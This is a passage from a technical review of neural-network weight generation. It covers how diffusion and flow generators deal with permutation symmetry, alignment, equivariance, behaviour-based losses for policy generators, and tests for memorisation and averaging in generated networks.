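The simplest way to teach a generator about reordering is to train it on reordered copies of its training networks. Producing the copies takes almost no compute, since none of them needs training. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generative Modeling of Weights* with HyperDiffusion, a diffusion model that generates small networks, each representing the shape of an aeroplane. They added one, three or seven reordered copies of each training network and doubled the number of training epochs.

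HyperDiffusion produced no meaningful shapes with one added copy, and its training did not converge with three or more. Piven and colleagues list HyperDiffusion among the methods whose training networks are related by construction, so the added copies probably destroyed a correspondence the generator relied on. Kim and colleagues' robot-arm generator failed in much the same way when they shuffled its training policies.

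The copies also cover very little of what the generator would have to learn. Even in the classifiers with 1,266 weights, the units in the hidden layers of 16 and 8 can be arranged in 16! × 8!, or about 8 × 10¹⁷, orders. Seven extra copies make the distribution more complicated without showing that all the orders are equally good.

A generator can still work when reordered copies are added to its training data. G.pt, a diffusion model that takes a weight vector and a target loss and outputs improved weights, was trained on such copies. Its digit classifiers were 94.0% accurate, compared with 94.4% for the training networks. But G.pt had millions of checkpoints to learn from, and the classifiers were small enough for Zeng and colleagues to check every possible order when searching for the nearest training network.

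Another use of reordered copies is to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses a weight vector into a short code and then rebuilds it. If all the copies of a network had the same code, a generator could work with the codes and ignore the order of the units. Hyper-Representations, an earlier weight generator, has an autoencoder trained to give reordered copies similar codes. Zeng and colleagues tested whether this worked by passing classifiers and their equivalent copies through it and comparing the rebuilt networks:

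| Change to the classifier | Difference in accuracy after rebuilding | Overlap in errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 1 |
| Hidden units reordered | 6.01 points | 0.62 |
| Signs flipped | 5.82 points | 0.19 |

The overlap is the number of test images that both rebuilt networks get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. For comparison, the original classifiers differ from one another by 12.72 points on average. The autoencoder had therefore learned only part of the permutation symmetry. It was trained on copies that were reordered but not sign-flipped, which may explain the much lower overlap in the last row.

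One can also penalise a generator for treating reordered copies differently. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Weight*, built a diffusion model that produces a small add-on for an image classifier from a description of the classes. If P reorders the hidden units and ε(w) is the model's prediction of the noise in w, their penalty is

‖ε(Pw) − Pε(w)‖²,

which is zero when reordering the input reorders the prediction in the same way. They report that this worked better than reordered copies alone. The penalty only encourages the property, however, and it covers only part of the symmetry in their case. Their add-on consists of two layers with 16 values between them and no activation function, so any invertible 16 × 16 matrix can transform those values, provided the second layer undoes the transformation.

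### Aligning the training networks first

Aligning the training networks before training the generator removes most of the variation in neuron order. SANE, the successor to Hyper-Representations, aligns them all to one reference network by weight matching. It then trains an autoencoder on the aligned networks and reordered copies of them, and generates new networks by decoding sampled codes.

Erdogan (2025), in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, combined alignment with flow matching and removed differences in scale by normalising each ReLU unit so that its incoming weights lie on a sphere. A straight path between two points on the sphere passes through its inside, where the weights are too small, so one of Erdogan's three models moves along the surface instead. For small networks on easy tasks, the generated weights were sometimes as good as trained ones. On handwritten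 digits, they reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the networks used as training data. On harder tasks, averaging the predictions of several generated networks made up much of the difference.

Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, used a plain fully connected network as v and fed it the whole list of weights. They trained 100 networks from different random weights for each task, aligned them to one reference, and compared the generator with an identical one trained on the unaligned networks. These are the average accuracies of the generated classifiers:

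| Generated networks | Width of v | Aligned | Not aligned | Training networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 64 | 57.8% | 25.5% | 96.3% |
| | 128 | 91.7% | 89.7% | |
| | 512 | 96.2% | 96.2% | |
| Vision transformer, small photographs | 64 | 43.1% | 12.7% | 83.3% |
| | 128 | 69.1% | 41.2% | |
| | 384 | 83.0% | 82.6% | |

Alignment helped the small generators a lot and the large ones hardly at all. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a generator with enough capacity can make up for the lack of alignment. But 100 networks are few enough for a large generator to learn each one separately, in which case the order of their neurons doesn't matter.

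Their larger networks give another reason for caution. ResNet-18 has too many weights to generate directly, so they first compressed the weight vectors with principal component analysis, which describes each vector by its position along the main directions in which the training vectors differ. A hundred vectors differ in at most 99 independent directions, so every generated ResNet-18 is a weighted combination of the training networks. An even mixture of unaligned ResNets would almost certainly fail, yet the networks from the unaligned generator were 93.4% accurate. Each combination therefore probably consisted mostly of one training network.

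### Building the symmetry into the generator

Piven and colleagues took a third approach and built a permutation-equivariant generator. If P reorders the hidden units of a network, their v satisfies

v(Pw, t) = Pv(w, t)

for every P, whatever its training data. The generator treats the noisy network as a graph, with a node for each unit and a connection for each weight. In each round, every node collects messages from the nodes it is connected to, adds them up and updates its own state. All the hidden units in a layer use the same learned functions, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so reordering the units reorders the results and changes nothing else. The inputs and outputs of the network have labels of their own, because their order is fixed.

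The ideal v also has this property. Independent training runs are equally likely to produce a network with its units in any order, and reordering doesn't change the noise distribution. The pair (Pw₀, Pw₁) is therefore as likely as the pair (w₀, w₁). For every line that passes through w at time t, an equally likely reordered line passes through Pw at the same time, so the average direction at Pw is the average direction at w, reordered. The formula for the two controllers has this symmetry, since swapping the units of w reverses the sign of w·A, which turns A·tanh(…) into B·tanh(…).

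A collection of 10,000 classifiers is too small to show this symmetry, because the units in two hidden layers of 32 can be ordered in about 7 × 10⁷⁰ ways. An equivariant generator doesn't have to learn the symmetry, because whatever it learns from one network also applies to every reordered copy.

Such a generator doesn't need aligned data. Reordering a training network w₁ into Pw₁ doesn't change the expected loss. Because v is equivariant and reordering doesn't change distances, the loss for the noise w₀ and the target Pw₁ equals the loss for the noise P⁻¹w₀ and the target w₁, where P⁻¹ undoes the reordering. The noise P⁻¹w₀ is exactly as likely as w₀, so the two losses have the same average over the noise. This holds even if every training network gets its own P. When Piven and colleagues retrained their digit generator on aligned networks, the average accuracy was 94.3%, compared with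 94.4% without alignment.

The noise is essential because it is the only thing that distinguishes the hidden units of a layer at the start. An equivariant generator that received only a command would have to give every unit in a layer the same weights. One unit could then replace the whole layer, as in the average over all orders. Equivariance alone therefore can't fix a generator that maps each command to a single weight vector.

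### How the approaches compare

Piven and colleagues compared the approaches on 10,000 fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits and 50,000 convolutional classifiers of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 data set), each trained from different random weights. The table shows average test accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

| Generator | Aligned data | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
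| Training networks | – | 95.9% | 79.6% |
| Equivariant flow | no | 94.4% | 75.3% |
| SANE, sampling close to stored codes | yes | 93.9% | 72.9% |
| SANE, sampling from one bell curve | yes | 16.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepWeightFlow | yes | 72.9% | 39.6% |
| DeepWeightFlow | no | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Transformer flow | no | 72.0% | 43.7% |
| p-diff | no | 9.9% | 10.0% |

DeepWeightFlow succeeds only with alignment, and even then it remains far behind the equivariant generator. Piven and colleagues tried 36 combinations of width, batch size and learning rate on the unaligned digit classifiers, and none exceeded about 11%, so bad settings don't explain the failure without alignment.

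SANE generates accurate networks when it samples codes close to those of stored networks, but the results are nearly identical to the stored networks. If it instead samples from a single bell curve fitted to all the stored codes, the generated networks barely work. Even with aligned data, most codes between the stored ones seem to produce useless networks.

The transformer's result shows that a generator can work despite symmetry. It had no built-in equivariance and was trained on unaligned networks, yet it did about as well as DeepWeightFlow with alignment. Capacity was probably the deciding factor on the digits. The two transformers with 8 million parameters stayed at chance, while the three with 16 million scored between 63% and 72%. The equivariant generator for digits also had only 8 million parameters.

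Part of the equivariant generator's lead comes from an extra step. After generating a network, Piven and colleagues mixed in fresh noise and reran the last part of the path, and they did this ten times. Without this step, accuracy was 92.6% on the digits and 72.1% on the photographs, still well ahead of every other flow in the table.

Their experiment with the 1,266-weight classifiers helps to explain why Gupta and colleagues found alignment unimportant. Here DeepWeightFlow has about 10 million parameters and the equivariant generator 2 million:

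| Training networks | Equivariant flow | DeepWeightFlow, aligned | DeepWeightFlow, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.3% | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| 800 | 80.0% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| 3,000 | 86.5% | 80.4% | 12.1% |
| 12,000 | 87.1% | 49.4% | 15.6% |
| 50,000 | 87.2% | 59.6% | 14.1% |

With 100 training networks, the number Gupta and colleagues used, alignment makes no difference, and DeepWeightFlow's outputs are almost exact copies of those networks. With 3,000, DeepWeightFlow can no longer store them all, and alignment becomes decisive. The equivariant generator doesn't simply copy, so it is the least accurate of the three at first, but it improves with more data.

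An equivariant generator can also handle networks of different sizes, because it applies the same functions to every node. Piven and colleagues trained a single generator on 100,000 classifiers of 16 different shapes, for 20 tabular data sets. The networks it generated had an average accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 83.2% for the training networks. It could also generate networks with hidden layers half as wide as any it had seen for a given task. These averaged 79.0%, compared with 79.5% for networks of that size trained directly. But on a letter-recognition task, the generated narrow networks scored only 54.4%, while those trained directly scored 79.5%.

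### Asking for something between two stored groups

A policy generator is most useful if it can produce policies for returns absent from its training data. In their closest test of this, Piven and colleagues used classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained 5,000 classifiers on data from California and 5,000 on data from Puerto Rico, where incomes are lower. They then trained an equivariant generator with an extra input c, which was 0 for the Californian classifiers and 1 for the Puerto Rican ones.

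After training, Piven and colleagues set c to values between 0.4 and 0.6. The generated classifiers worked in both places, performing about as well as the averaged outputs of one Californian and one Puerto Rican network. They also averaged the weights of 50 such pairs. Plain averaging made performance worse, and aligning the networks first improved it.

The generator thus found useful networks between two groups without needing a common arrangement, but both groups solved nearly the same problem with the same inputs. The 44 inputs and 2,562 weights also make this an easier case than most control policies. Unlike a return of 150, a value of c = 0.5 does not specify a measurable target.

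### What is known about generated policies

*Make-An-Agent* (2024) describes a diffusion model that generates policies from an example of the desired behaviour. An autoencoder compresses each policy's weights into a code, and a second model compresses the policy's trajectory, the record of what happened when it ran. The diffusion model then learns to produce the code from the compressed trajectory. Its training data contain tens of thousands of policies and their trajectories.

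A trajectory is a much more specific command than a return. Two policies that behave quite differently may both score 150, but they are less likely to produce the same trajectory. Commanding a trajectory should therefore reduce the number of different behaviours that fit the command. It does not reduce the number of ways to arrange a policy's hidden units, because reordering them leaves the trajectory unchanged.

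Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They trained their patch-based generator on policies for a simulated robot arm and asked it for policies with layer widths it had seen and with combinations it had not. They compared it with SANE and with D2NWG, a latent diffusion method that pads every network to the same length. These are the success rates:

| Task | Training policies | Kim and colleagues, seen / unseen | D2NWG, seen / unseen |
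|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 98% | 98% / 99% | 98% / 59% |
| Push a cube | 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 89% |
| Stack cubes | 94% | 91% / 86% | 90% / 42% |

SANE never exceeded 6%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how SANE numbers the pieces of a network, since changing the width of one layer shifts the numbers of all later pieces.

D2NWG does not treat permutations specially, yet it matched the training policies almost exactly on shapes it had seen. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training policies all came from hypernetworks and so already had a similar structure. The result doesn't show that D2NWG could learn from policies trained separately in the ordinary way.

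The success rates also come from the best 10 of every 100 generated policies. This is reasonable if one can test policies before using them, but it can hide many failures. A generator that produced 80 useless mixtures and 20 good policies could have the same score as one that never failed.

Neither of these policy generators takes a return as its command. G.pt comes closer because it accepts a target loss, and its developers also released a version for Cart-Pole policies. But Zeng and colleagues examined only G.pt's digit classifiers, so their results do not show how well it generates policies.

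An equivariant flow with the return as an extra input would be a natural candidate for a policy generator. It could learn from independently trained policies, and it could pick one of several behaviours with the same return instead of averaging them. Piven and colleagues did not test it on policies, and size would be one obstacle. The policies of Faccio and colleagues have 65,536 weights between their hidden layers alone, and each would be a separate connection in the graph. The graph for the digit classifiers had only 1,386 connections, because Piven and colleagues stored the first layer's weights inside the nodes. They name memory and computing time as the main barriers to larger networks. Training time is an obstacle even at the present size. The 50,000 photograph classifiers took about 86 seconds each to train, which is some 50 days if they are trained one after another. Training the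 generator took another 60 hours on eight graphics processors.

The other obstacle is that those policies use tanh, so sign flips as well as reorderings can leave a policy unchanged. The generator of Piven and colleagues would treat a unit and its sign-flipped copy as different, so it would have to learn up to 2⁵¹² equivalent versions of each policy from data. The argument for permutation equivariance would also justify building in sign flips, since the usual random weights and the noise are both equally likely to be positive or negative.

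## Training the generator on behaviour instead of weights

A generator that outputs a single policy per command can also avoid outputting the mean of the stored weights, if its loss depends on the policy's behaviour rather than on how close its weights are to stored ones. All arrangements of a policy behave identically, so they have the same loss, and the generator can learn to output any one of them.

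### Two losses for the same pair of controllers

The controllers A = (1, −1, −1, 1) and B = −A from the worked example both compute a = −x. Suppose a generator outputs sA, and training adjusts only s. The output is A at s = 1, B at s = −1, and their mean at s = 0. Since s scales both the incoming and the outgoing weights, the policy is a = −s²x.

The average squared distance to the weights of A and B is

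½‖sA − A‖² + ½‖sA + A‖² = 4(s² + 1).

A behavioural loss can compare actions instead of weights. Both controllers output −1 at position 1 and 1 at position −1, so the mean squared error over these two positions is (s² − 1)².

| s | Gain | Weight loss | Behavioural loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (controller A) | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0 (the mean) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.56 |
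| −1 (controller B) | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The weight loss has one minimum, at the policy that never acts. The behavioural loss has a minimum at each controller and a peak between them. Gradient descent on the behavioural loss leads from s = 0.1 to A and from s = −0.1 to B. It gets stuck only if it starts at exactly s = 0. A generator that can set all four weights separately has more solutions, because every rescaled copy of A or B also has zero loss.

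Different training runs can therefore end at different arrangements. The 128 graph hypernetworks of Kim and colleagues all learned to imitate the same expert, yet the weight vectors of policies from different hypernetworks were almost at right angles. Averaging the policy weights from two such generators would bring back the problem of averaging differently arranged networks.

### How GoGePo learns from returns

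For a policy generator, the obvious behavioural loss is the squared difference between the policy's return and the command, (J(G(c)) − c)². Gradient descent can't minimise it directly, because the return comes from running the policy in an environment, and the program usually has no way to compute how it would change with each weight. GoGePo, the generator of Faccio and colleagues, therefore includes an evaluator V, a second network that predicts a policy's return. Training repeats three steps:

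1. The generator receives a command and outputs a policy. The program adds noise to the weights, runs the policy for one episode, and stores its weights and return in a buffer.
2. The program trains the evaluator on stored policies to minimise (r − V(θ))², where r is the return that the policy with weights θ achieved.
3. It draws returns r from the buffer and trains the generator to minimise (r − V(G(r)))², leaving the evaluator unchanged.

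After every episode, the evaluator gets 5 updates and the generator 20. The stored weights serve only to train the evaluator. Step 3 uses the returns alone, so the generator has no weight vector to copy and no mean to fit. (UDRLPG drops the evaluator and uses the stored weights as targets.)

### Why the arrangement does not affect the evaluator

The evaluator never reads the policy's weights as a list. It feeds 200 probing states x₁, …, x₂₀₀ to the policy, collects the resulting actions and passes them to a network U with two hidden layers, which outputs the predicted return:

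V(θ) = U(π_θ(x₁), …, π_θ(x₂₀₀)).

Here π_θ(x) is the policy's action in state x. The probing states start as random numbers between 0 and 1. Training adjusts them together with U, so they should become states where a policy's action indicates how good the policy is.

Two policies that differ only in the order of their hidden units take the same action in every probing state, so V predicts the same return for both. The same holds for rescaled ReLU policies and sign-flipped tanh policies. Nobody has to work out the symmetries in advance. GoGePo's own policies use tanh, so rescaling can change their actions, and the evaluator can respond to that change.

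The generator's training signal passes through the evaluator, so it has the same property. By the chain rule,

∂V/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂U/∂aᵢ)(∂π_θ(xᵢ)/∂θ),

where aᵢ is the action in probing state i. If a small change in the weights leaves all 200 actions as they were, it is at right angles to every term in the sum, and the gradient has no component in that direction.

Controller A shows this with a single probing position, x = 1. The gradient of its action there is (−1, 0, 1, 0), with the incoming weights listed first. Rescaling both units moves the weights in the direction (1, −1, 1, −1), whose dot product with the gradient is −1 + 1 = 0. Making all four weights larger in magnitude changes the gain. It moves them in the direction (1, −1, −1, 1), whose dot product with the gradient is −2.

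However, the probing actions are only a sample of a policy's behaviour. Two policies can match in all 200 probing states and still act differently in another state that determines the return.

### What the evaluator costs

The evaluator is a second network to train, and its predictions are reliable only for policies similar to those in the buffer. Step 3 can make its errors worse, because it searches for weights with the right predicted return and may find ones for which the prediction is wrong.

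Suppose the buffer for the worked example holds only policies with gains of 0.4 and 0.6, which have returns of −2.75 and −1.56. An evaluator that fits a straight line through these two points predicts that the return keeps rising with the gain. If the command is 0, which is slightly more than any policy can achieve, the generator outputs a gain of 0.86. The actual return is −1.13, better than both stored policies. If the command is 10, the generator outputs a gain of 2.55, and the actual return is about −515.

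This is why Faccio and colleagues raise their commands gradually. They ask for a return 20 above the best so far, which worked slightly better than asking for the best return again. Running the new policy also helps correct the evaluator, because the policy enters the buffer with the return it achieved. A generator trained on a fixed buffer of policies, with no new episodes, would lack this correction.

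Training this way takes a lot of data. GoGePo used 100,000 environment steps on each of the two easier tasks below and 3 million on each of the others. The table compares its final returns with those of two methods that have no evaluator. Augmented random search (ARS) improves a single policy by trying random changes to its weights. Ordinary upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL) imitates recorded actions instead of generating policies.

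| Task | GoGePo | ARS | UDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 980 | 936 | 219 |
| MountainCar | 93 | 55 | −3 |
| Swimmer | 334 | 342 | 78 |
| Hopper | 2,589 | 2,340 | 1,010 |

GoGePo is at least competitive with ARS, even though ARS was tuned separately for each task and GoGePo used the same settings for all of them.

### Commands that GoGePo did not follow

Faccio and colleagues also gave the trained generators commands across the whole range of returns. On Swimmer and Hopper, the policies' returns followed the commands fairly closely. On InvertedPendulum and MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, the returns tended to jump from low to high as the commanded return increased.

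Faccio and colleagues say that intermediate returns may be hard or impossible to achieve because some optimal policies are simple, or because reaching a goal can bring a large reward. The second reason would explain the step on MountainCar. The car earns 100 points at the top of the hill and loses at most 0.1 per step for pushing, so successful policies usually score around 90, and a policy that never reaches the top scores zero or less. To score 50, a policy would have to push at full force for about 500 steps before reaching the top, or succeed from only some starting positions.

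The evaluator V may contribute too. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, so V could predict a return of 50 for a policy near the boundary between failure and success, when its actual return is either 0 or 90. If the predicted return V(G(c)) matches the command c but the measured return doesn't, the error comes from the evaluator.

GoGePo found very good policies on both tasks despite the steps. The steps matter to someone who wants a policy of a particular, mediocre quality.

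### Matching actions instead of returns

A generator that can learn from demonstrations doesn't need an evaluator. The error in a generated policy's actions is differentiable, so the gradient can pass through the policy back to the generator. Han and colleagues describe this as the usual way to train hypernetworks.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues used this approach to train HyperZero, which generates policies for new target speeds and torso lengths. They trained a separate expert for every setting and recorded 10 episodes of each. They then trained the generator to produce policies that match the experts' actions and networks that match the experts' estimates of future reward. The experts were trained independently, so their hidden units had no common order, but this didn't matter because the loss didn't use their weights.

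Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *HyPoGen*, kept the action loss but changed the generator. It starts from one learned weight vector θ₀, in compressed form, and applies eight updates that imitate gradient steps:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + λₖψₖ.

The generator computes the step size λₖ and the direction ψₖ from the current weights and the task description, without demonstrations for the new task. Training minimises only the final policy's action error, yet on a running task the error fell with every update, from 71.5 after the first to 1.6 after the eighth.

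Ren and colleagues trained on 20% of the settings and tested on the rest. When a simulated cheetah had to run at new speeds, HyPoGen's policies earned an average return of 819, compared with 696 for HyperZero's and 870 for experts trained on those speeds. When both speed and torso length varied, HyPoGen's average was only 624, against 927 for the experts. In a separate experiment, a robot arm had to lift a cube with a new controller stiffness. HyPoGen's policies succeeded in 97% of attempts and HyperZero's in none, though the two were about equal when only the cube's size varied. Both generators learn from actions, so the differences between them come from their design and aren't evidence for training on behaviour instead of weights. But the results do show that a generator can come close to independently trained experts without aligning the experts' weights.

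Matching actions also leads to averaging when the same input comes with different behaviours. The controllers with gains of 0.4 and 2 have the same return, but a generator trained to match the actions of both will output the mean gain, 1.2, and exceed the command. A loss on the return has a minimum at each original gain and none at 1.2. HyperZero and HyPoGen avoid the problem because each setting has only one expert.

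Faccio and colleagues blame this kind of averaging for UDRL's poor results. That is plausible, but UDRL differs from GoGePo in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

### Using both losses together

A behavioural loss may not be enough alone. In *Structure Is Not Enough*, Meynent, Melev and colleagues (2025) trained SANE's autoencoder to compress and rebuild image classifiers with 10,853 weights each. Their weight loss was the squared distance between the original and rebuilt weights, and their behavioural loss compared the outputs of the original and rebuilt networks on 256 training images.

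With the weight loss and no behavioural loss, the rebuilt weights were close to the originals, but the networks were much less accurate. With the behavioural loss and no weight loss, the rebuilt networks agreed with the originals even less often. Using both losses gave by far the highest agreement.

Their analysis of the gradients suggests why. If the rebuilt weights are off by a small amount Δθ, the weight loss corrects them in proportion to Δθ, and the behavioural loss in proportion to FΔθ, where

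F ≈ (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

and Jᵢ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on image i with respect to its weights. Multiplying by F removes errors that don't affect the outputs and enlarges those that affect them strongly. For controller A and the positions 1 and −1, F turns the rescaling direction (1, −1, 1, −1) into zeros and leaves (1, −1, −1, 1), which changes the gain, as it is.

The loss on weights makes no such distinction. *Hyper-Representations as Generative Models* (2022) found that layers with small weights added little to the squared error, so the autoencoder reconstructed them poorly until the researchers normalised the loss for each layer.

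The formula with F holds only when the rebuilt network is already close to the original. Further away, the behavioural gradient can be a poor guide, and it is zero at the policy that never acts. A likely explanation for the result is that the weight loss brings the network close enough for the behavioural loss to work.

This combination suits an autoencoder because every network has exactly one target, namely itself. A policy generator may have several stored policies for one command, and then the weight loss pulls it towards their mean again. In the example with A and B, suppose the weight loss gets a share β of the total and the behavioural loss gets the rest. The best gain is then

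k = 1 − 2β/(1 − β).

At β = 0.1, the share that Meynent and colleagues used, the gain is 0.78 and the return is −1.22. Once β reaches one third, the only minimum is the policy that never acts. The exact numbers depend on how one scales the two losses. Aligning the stored policies first would probably be safer, as would using the weight loss only early in training.

The inputs used for the comparison also matter. Meynent and colleagues point out that two classifiers can behave alike on images similar to their training data and differently elsewhere, so using unrelated inputs makes the autoencoder copy behaviour that the classifiers' training never determined. For a policy, the natural inputs are the states it visits.

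### Text-to-LoRA

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of training on one generator, a hypernetwork that turns a written description of a task into an adapter for a language model. The adapters use LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the shorter side of each thin matrix is 8, an adapter needs 65,536 numbers to change W instead of 16.8 million.

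Adapters also have many equivalent forms, because an invertible matrix can transform B and A without changing their product, as with an attention head's queries and keys. A loss on the numbers in A and B treats these forms as different, even though they all give the language model the same output.

In the first kind of training, called reconstruction, the generator learns to reproduce the weights of existing adapters. In the second, the program inserts the generated adapter into the language model, compares the model's answers with the correct ones, and passes the gradient of the error back to the generator.

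After training to reconstruct nine existing adapters for known tasks, the generator produced versions that performed as well as the originals. For new tasks, training on the answers worked better. With 479 training tasks, this approach averaged 66.3% on benchmarks the generator had not trained on, compared with 61.8% for reconstruction, according to The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training*. On eight benchmarks, the generator reached 74.0%, close to the 75.8% of adapters trained separately for each task.

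The researchers' explanation is that training on the tasks groups similar ones more effectively. This fits *Latent Merger*, in which Yang and colleagues found that separately trained adapters were almost at right angles to one another. If two similar tasks have unrelated adapters, a generator trained by reconstruction has little information about what adapter to produce for a task between them. Training on answers lets it produce similar adapters for similar tasks. The 4.5-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of mode averaging, though, because the two kinds of training also give the generator different information.

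Training on answers takes more compute per step, since the gradient has to pass through the whole language model. Later work has still used this approach. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains its generator this way to produce a separate adapter for each query. *vSFT* (2026) makes an adapter generator part of an agent, which uses it to update its own weights in response to a supervisor's verbal feedback.

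## Checking generated networks for averaging and copying

A generator can match the accuracy of its training networks by copying them, and it can produce networks that look highly original but don't work. Evaluations therefore have to measure performance and novelty on the same outputs.

G.pt shows that novelty alone can be misleading. Zeng and colleagues trained its diffusion model in several sizes and measured how far each generated digit classifier was from the nearest training network. When the diffusion model had fewer layers, the average distance rose from 2.25 to 3.70, close to the 3.64 between neighbouring training networks. But the classifiers' accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6%, so the extra distance probably came from damage rather than new solutions.

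### Distance to the nearest training network

Zeng and colleagues examined four generators: HyperDiffusion, which generates aeroplane shapes, and Hyper-Representations, G.pt and p-diff, which generate image classifiers. For each generated network, they found the training network with the closest weights. For comparison, they measured the distance from each training network to the nearest other training network.

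Measuring the distance between two networks' weights directly can miss a copy whose hidden units are in a different order, so the search for copies among G.pt's outputs covered every order. The autoencoder in Hyper-Representations distorts the weights it rebuilds, so Zeng and colleagues compared the generated networks with rebuilt training networks instead of the originals.

| Generator | Training network to nearest other | Generated network to nearest training network |
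|---|---|---|
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 |
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 |
| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 |

The evidence of copying is clearest for HyperDiffusion. 94.4% of its outputs were within a distance of 10 of a training network, while no two training networks were within 50 of each other. The evidence is weaker for G.pt, whose outputs were 62% as far from the nearest training network as the training networks were from one another. The outputs of p-diff were farther from its training networks than those networks were from one another, because the training networks all come from one run.

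A second check is to compare the networks' predictions. Classifiers from Hyper-Representations gave the same answer as their nearest training network on 98.5% of test images, compared with 75.6% for neighbouring training networks. For G.pt, the two figures were 98.2% and 97.9%. This is weak evidence about copying, since two classifiers that are both 94.5% accurate must agree on at least 89% of the images anyway.

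A generator should also beat the simplest way of making a new network, adding random noise to an existing one. Zeng and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that the noisy copies were about as similar to the training networks as the generated networks were. For classifiers, they measured similarity by how much the networks' errors overlapped. At the same overlap, noisy copies were often at least as accurate as the outputs of G.pt and Hyper-Representations. HyperDiffusion's shapes were no better than those from noisy copies.

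Shorter training, dropout and different model sizes did not solve the problem. But diffusion models don't always copy when trained with this much data. Zeng and colleagues trained one on 2,749 photographs of flowers, the same number of examples HyperDiffusion had, and it produced new images.

### Why p-diff can succeed by generating the mean

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced both p-diff and the error-overlap measure in *Neural Network Diffusion*. In their main experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 to sort small photographs into 100 categories. They then trained only its last two normalisation layers for another 300 steps and saved those two layers after every step. They trained p-diff on these 300 checkpoints and inserted its outputs into the otherwise unchanged network.

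The generated networks were accurate, and their errors overlapped less with the checkpoints' errors than those of similarly accurate noisy copies did. Wang and colleagues concluded that p-diff was not just memorising, although it mostly memorised when they gave it only 10 checkpoints.

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment and confirmed the advantage over noise, but found a simpler explanation. The generated values of each weight clustered around the mean of its training values. They therefore compared p-diff's outputs with two other kinds of network. One was the average of 16 randomly chosen checkpoints. For the other, they drew each weight from a bell curve fitted to its values in the checkpoints. Both kinds had weights similar to those of p-diff's outputs and closely matched them in accuracy and error overlap.

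The distances fit this explanation. A generated network was 5.4 from its nearest checkpoint, and its average distance to the checkpoints was 6.3. A copy would be very close to one checkpoint, while a network near the middle of the collection would be about equally far from all of them.

The original results also suggest this. The network made by averaging the checkpoints' weights had an accuracy of 77.7%, the same as the mean for p-diff's 200 outputs. The best output reached 77.9%, compared with 77.4% for the best checkpoint. p-diff's small lead over the averaged network may therefore come from picking the best of 200 outputs.

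Averaging works here because the checkpoints share an arrangement. They are at most 300 steps apart, and the fixed layers around the two normalisation layers prevent hidden units from swapping positions. The average also smooths out fluctuations from the last steps of training, which can make it better than any single checkpoint.

Novelty should be judged against independently trained networks, because the distance to the nearest checkpoint makes p-diff look much more novel than it is. p-diff's outputs were 18 times as far from the nearest checkpoint as the checkpoints were from one another. But when Zeng and colleagues trained 20 networks from different random weights, each was 44.1 from its nearest neighbour.

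By contrast, p-diff did no better than guessing on the independently trained classifiers of Piven and colleagues. Their test set has equally many photographs of each of ten kinds, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores exactly 10%. The classifiers p-diff generated had a mean accuracy of 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for untrained networks. Their answers therefore seem to have barely depended on the photograph, as might happen with an average of many differently arranged networks. This is only weak evidence of averaging, because a generator that failed for another reason could produce the same result.

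### A score that combines performance and similarity

Piven and colleagues describe each generated network by three numbers:

- its accuracy
- its highest error overlap with any training network
- its highest cosine similarity with any training network, after matching their hidden units.

The third number, weight similarity, reveals copies that error overlap does not. When Piven and colleagues added noise to classifiers of small photographs, the noisy copies had an error overlap of 0.610 with the training set, almost the same as the 0.609 for independently trained networks. But the weight similarity was 0.995 for the noisy copies and 0.609 for the independent networks.

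A good generator should reproduce the values typical of independent training, including the usual similarity between networks. Piven and colleagues therefore compute the same three numbers for 1,000 training networks, comparing each with all the others. They divide each number by the larger of m and 1 − m, where m is its mean over these networks, so that the three have similar influence. They then pair the generated networks with an equal number of training networks so that the root mean square distance between partners, W, is as small as possible. The joint score is

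1 − W/√3,

with W averaged over 100 random selections of training networks and any negative score set to zero. These are the results for digit classifiers:

| Networks | Accuracy | Error overlap | Weight similarity | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training networks | 95.9% | 0.559 | 0.557 | 1 |
| Noisy copies | 92.2% | 0.403 | 0.971 | 0.54 |
| Transformer flow | 72.0% | 0.138 | 0.555 | 0.54 |
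| SANE, sampling close to stored codes | 93.9% | 0.470 | 0.941 | 0.59 |
| Equivariant flow | 94.4% | 0.469 | 0.553 | 0.91 |

The averages in the table are enough to estimate the score. SANE's differences from the training networks are 0.02, 0.09 and 0.38, or 0.02, 0.16 and 0.69 after scaling. Their root mean square after scaling is 0.41, which gives a score of 0.59. Almost all of the reduction in score comes from weight similarity, because SANE's outputs are close to copies of the training networks.

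On photographs, the equivariant generator scored 0.92 and the best alternative, again SANE, scored 0.64. To check the score itself, Piven and colleagues trained new classifiers with the same recipe but different seeds. These scored 0.99 on digits and 0.995 on photographs, as expected of independent networks.

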